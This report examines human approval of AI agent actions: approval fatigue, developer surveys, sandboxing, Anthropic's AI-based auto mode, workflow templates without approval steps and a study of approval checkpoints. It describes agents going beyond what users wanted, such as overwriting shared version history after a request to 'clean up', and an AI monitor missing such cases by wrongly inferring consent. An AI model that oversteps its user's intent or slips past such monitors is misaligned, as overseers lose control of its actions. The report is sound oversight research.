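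Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message) by its customers' agents. About 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73 percent seemed to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8 percent seemed irreversible. An AI classified the calls, and Anthropic found that it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so 73 percent is probably too high. Human involvement was less common for the most complex tasks (67 percent) than for the simplest (87 percent), partly because approving hundreds of steps is difficult.

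The figure of 0.8 percent strongly supports requiring approval only for selected actions. In 1,000 tool calls, a person would need to approve about eight irreversible ones. But if these were spread evenly, a job with 50 calls would have a 33 percent chance of including at least one irreversible call, so an organization can't ignore them just because they are rare. Some reversible actions also need approval. The clinic can withdraw faulty software, but by then the software may have misfiled a day's results.

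### What a 93 percent approval rate means

Users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic says elsewhere that people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows, which it calls approval fatigue.

The approval rate cannot show how many approvals result from fatigue. Suppose three people each receive 1,000 requests, some of which they should reject.

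| | Requests that deserve rejection | Share of those rejected | Share of good requests rejected | Approval rate | Bad actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 70 | 100% | 0% | 93% | 0 |
| Inattentive reviewer | 200 | 35% | 0% | 93% | 130 |
| Fussy reviewer with a good agent | 10 | 30% | 6.8% | 93% | 7 |

The first reviewer catches every bad action, and the second approves almost two-thirds of them. The third reviewer's agent rarely goes wrong, and most of the actions this reviewer rejects are harmless, perhaps because the reviewer prefers a different method. This reviewer is also inattentive and approves seven of the ten bad actions, so a high approval rate can result from both good work by the agent and inattention by the reviewer. The only way to tell which case applies is to recheck some of the approved actions.

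People are tempted to approve an agent's requests without reading them because doing so usually does no harm. Someone who has approved 500 routine file edits has learned that reading them rarely matters. If the 501st request is to delete a database but looks much the same on screen, they may approve it out of habit. This goes further than automation bias, because they may not even have noticed what they were approving.

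### What developers say they do

Two surveys from the second half of 2026 asked people about these habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Response to permission requests | Share of 107 respondents |
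|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve them by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |

Most respondents therefore say they are more attentive when the stakes are higher. One interviewee called the careful approach "exhausting", and another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

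Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September about seven kinds of action by AI agents. They found that 64 percent often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was highest for access to the internet and other outside services, at 36 percent. It was lowest, as it should be, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, but even there it was 21 percent.

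Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Code review can miss harm from these actions, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who reported none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Careless approval may lead to incidents that people then know about, so the difference does not show that warnings make people careless. But a manager should not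 expect a warning alone to fix the problem.

How much freedom developers gave their agents depended more on the developer than on the activity. Average differences between developers accounted for 28 percent of the variation in their ratings, and average differences between activities, such as testing and security work, for only 2 percent. The other 70 percent includes differences in how each developer treats particular activities, so developers may well take the task into account, but they don't agree on which tasks need close supervision. If a clinic leaves the choice to each programmer, one may therefore require strict approval for a database change and another almost none for the same change.

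Both surveys relied on volunteers and on people's accounts of their own behavior. Wu and colleagues also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. People tend to overstate how carefully they read, so they may have paid less attention than they reported. But approving a harmless action without close review is often a sensible use of time, and the surveys did not measure whether the approvals led to damage.

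Developers appear to prefer selective approval. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Although 83 percent said agents reduced their workload, 63 percent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

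### Fewer requests with more information

Even a careful person can approve a harmful action if the request doesn't explain it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most requests in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line, while some ask for permission with no context. A command to run a file called "setup" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with a few involving both. Incident reports leave out cases where automatic approval did no harm, so these figures can't show how risky it is.

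A better approval request would state the action's effect, for example "change the units of 12,400 patient results; last backup two hours ago." Wu and colleagues found some support for showing people concrete details. Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without close review, though these developers may already have been more careful.

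Another approach is to confine the agent so that it needs to ask less often. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, which lets the agent change files in its own workspace but blocks network access by default. InfoQ (2026) reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84 percent. Suppose a user previously received 100 requests and rejected 7. If the sandbox removes 84 requests that the user would have approved anyway, 16 remain, of which the user should reject 7, so reading each one is clearly worthwhile. However, a badly configured sandbox removes the requests without removing the danger.

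Anthropic's auto mode instead lets another AI model make most approval decisions. The agent can read files and edit its own project without approval, since programmers can review and reverse those edits. The second model checks riskier actions and by default blocks some of them, such as mass deletion or publishing to a live system. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, the agent stops and asks the user.

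In Anthropic's tests, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the shared record of earlier versions.

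By the cost rule, a free check with these error rates helps once about 0.5 percent of actions are dangerous, even if a wrong block does as much harm as a dangerous action. A wrong block usually does much less harm, because the agent tries another way, so the check is worthwhile even when far fewer actions are dangerous. The check is a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise approve everything. Anthropic admits that it may be a step backward for someone who reads every request carefully, and says it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

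Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked fewer unwanted actions than either approval of each action or automatic review by an AI. For most rules, people had chosen "ask," which left the decision for later, and they explicitly approved most of the unwanted actions when they came up.

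### Workflows with no approval step

Many automated workflows act without human approval. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined 6,003 public templates from n8n, a platform for connecting AI models to email, databases and other services. They traced whether an AI's output could lead to an outside action, such as sending a message, and what steps came between.

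| Path from the AI's output | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to an outside action | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| Through automatic checks or other workflow logic | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Through human approval | 167 | 2.8% |
| No outside action found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| Path unclear | 372 | 6.2% |

Of the 4,268 templates in which the AI's output could reach an outside action, only 3.9 percent included human approval. The figure for human involvement in Anthropic's data is 73 percent, but it measures something different. Anthropic counted any apparent involvement in individual tool calls, nearly half of them in software engineering, while Tang and colleagues looked for an explicit approval step in a template's design.

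The designs do not show how people use them in practice. Many public templates are demonstrations, and a company may add approval before it relies on one. The count can also miss approval that happens outside the workflow, such as when an AI saves a reply as a draft and a person later decides whether to send it. Many outside actions also do little harm, such as sending a colleague a summary. Approval is not a standard part of these designs, but the figures do not establish that 96 percent of them need it.

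Automatic checks can substitute well for human approval when the likely errors are easy to define. In one template, an AI reads invoices, and the workflow then repairs badly formatted output, checks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records. Only ambiguous invoices go to a person. Tang and colleagues point out that such checks don't establish that the AI read the invoice correctly. If it reads $1,900 as $7,900 and the record is new, the amount may look valid.

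Another template handles unanswered approval requests well. An AI improves a piece of text, and the workflow sends it to a person by email or chat. If the person approves, the workflow publishes the text. If nobody answers in time, it passes the request to a manager. Without such a rule, urgent work can be left waiting, or a designer might be tempted to treat silence as consent.

### Seven levels of human involvement

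*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of approval points. Their system uses AI agents to turn a research idea into a finished paper in 23 stages. They ran it on ten machine learning topics at each of seven levels of human involvement and scored the papers from 1 to 10, with 5 or more counting as acceptable.

| Human involvement | Valid papers, out of 10 | Average score of valid papers | Acceptable papers |
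|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Three points before the experiment | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Three points after the experiment | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Six targeted points, before and after | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Every stage | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Human guidance at six targeted points produced the best papers, much better than those produced with human approval at every stage. Guidance before the experiment made the plans feasible. For one topic, it cut the combinations of test conditions from 240 to 60. Guidance after the experiment kept the claims in line with the results, but it could not supply evidence that was missing because an experiment had failed.

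Seven of the eight valid papers from the targeted runs were acceptable, compared with two out of eight under full automation, which is fairly convincing evidence of an advantage for such a small experiment. The advantage over approval at every stage is less certain. The difference between seven out of eight and five out of ten could easily be chance, and two of the targeted runs produced no valid paper. If those runs count as zero, the lead in average score shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.6.

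It is also unclear why approving more stages would make a paper worse. Liu and colleagues say that approvals at unimportant stages add noise. But in their design, a stage gets the same guidance at every level of approval that covers it, so approval at every stage should have included the advice from the six targeted points. Some of the gap may therefore be due to chance. In the one case the paper describes in detail, the scores came from the system's own quality check, not from outside reviewers.

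Liu and colleagues wrote the interventions in advance, so no live person took part. The experiment did not measure the effect of fatigue, which would probably worsen the results for approval at every stage. It may also overstate the benefit of the targeted level, since real supervisors would not always know which six points mattered or what to say at each one.

The detailed case shows what a useful intervention can contain. The system had to compare ways of testing a model on data it had not seen. Without human involvement, it ran eight methods and got zero for all of them. An automatic warning flagged the identical results, but the run continued. The resulting paper passed the check against invented numbers, because the zeros were real measurements, and scored 4. At the targeted level, the system received guidance to make sure that the methods produced different results, and the paper scored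 8. A person who clicked "approve" at all 23 stages without asking whether the results differed would probably have let the zeros through.
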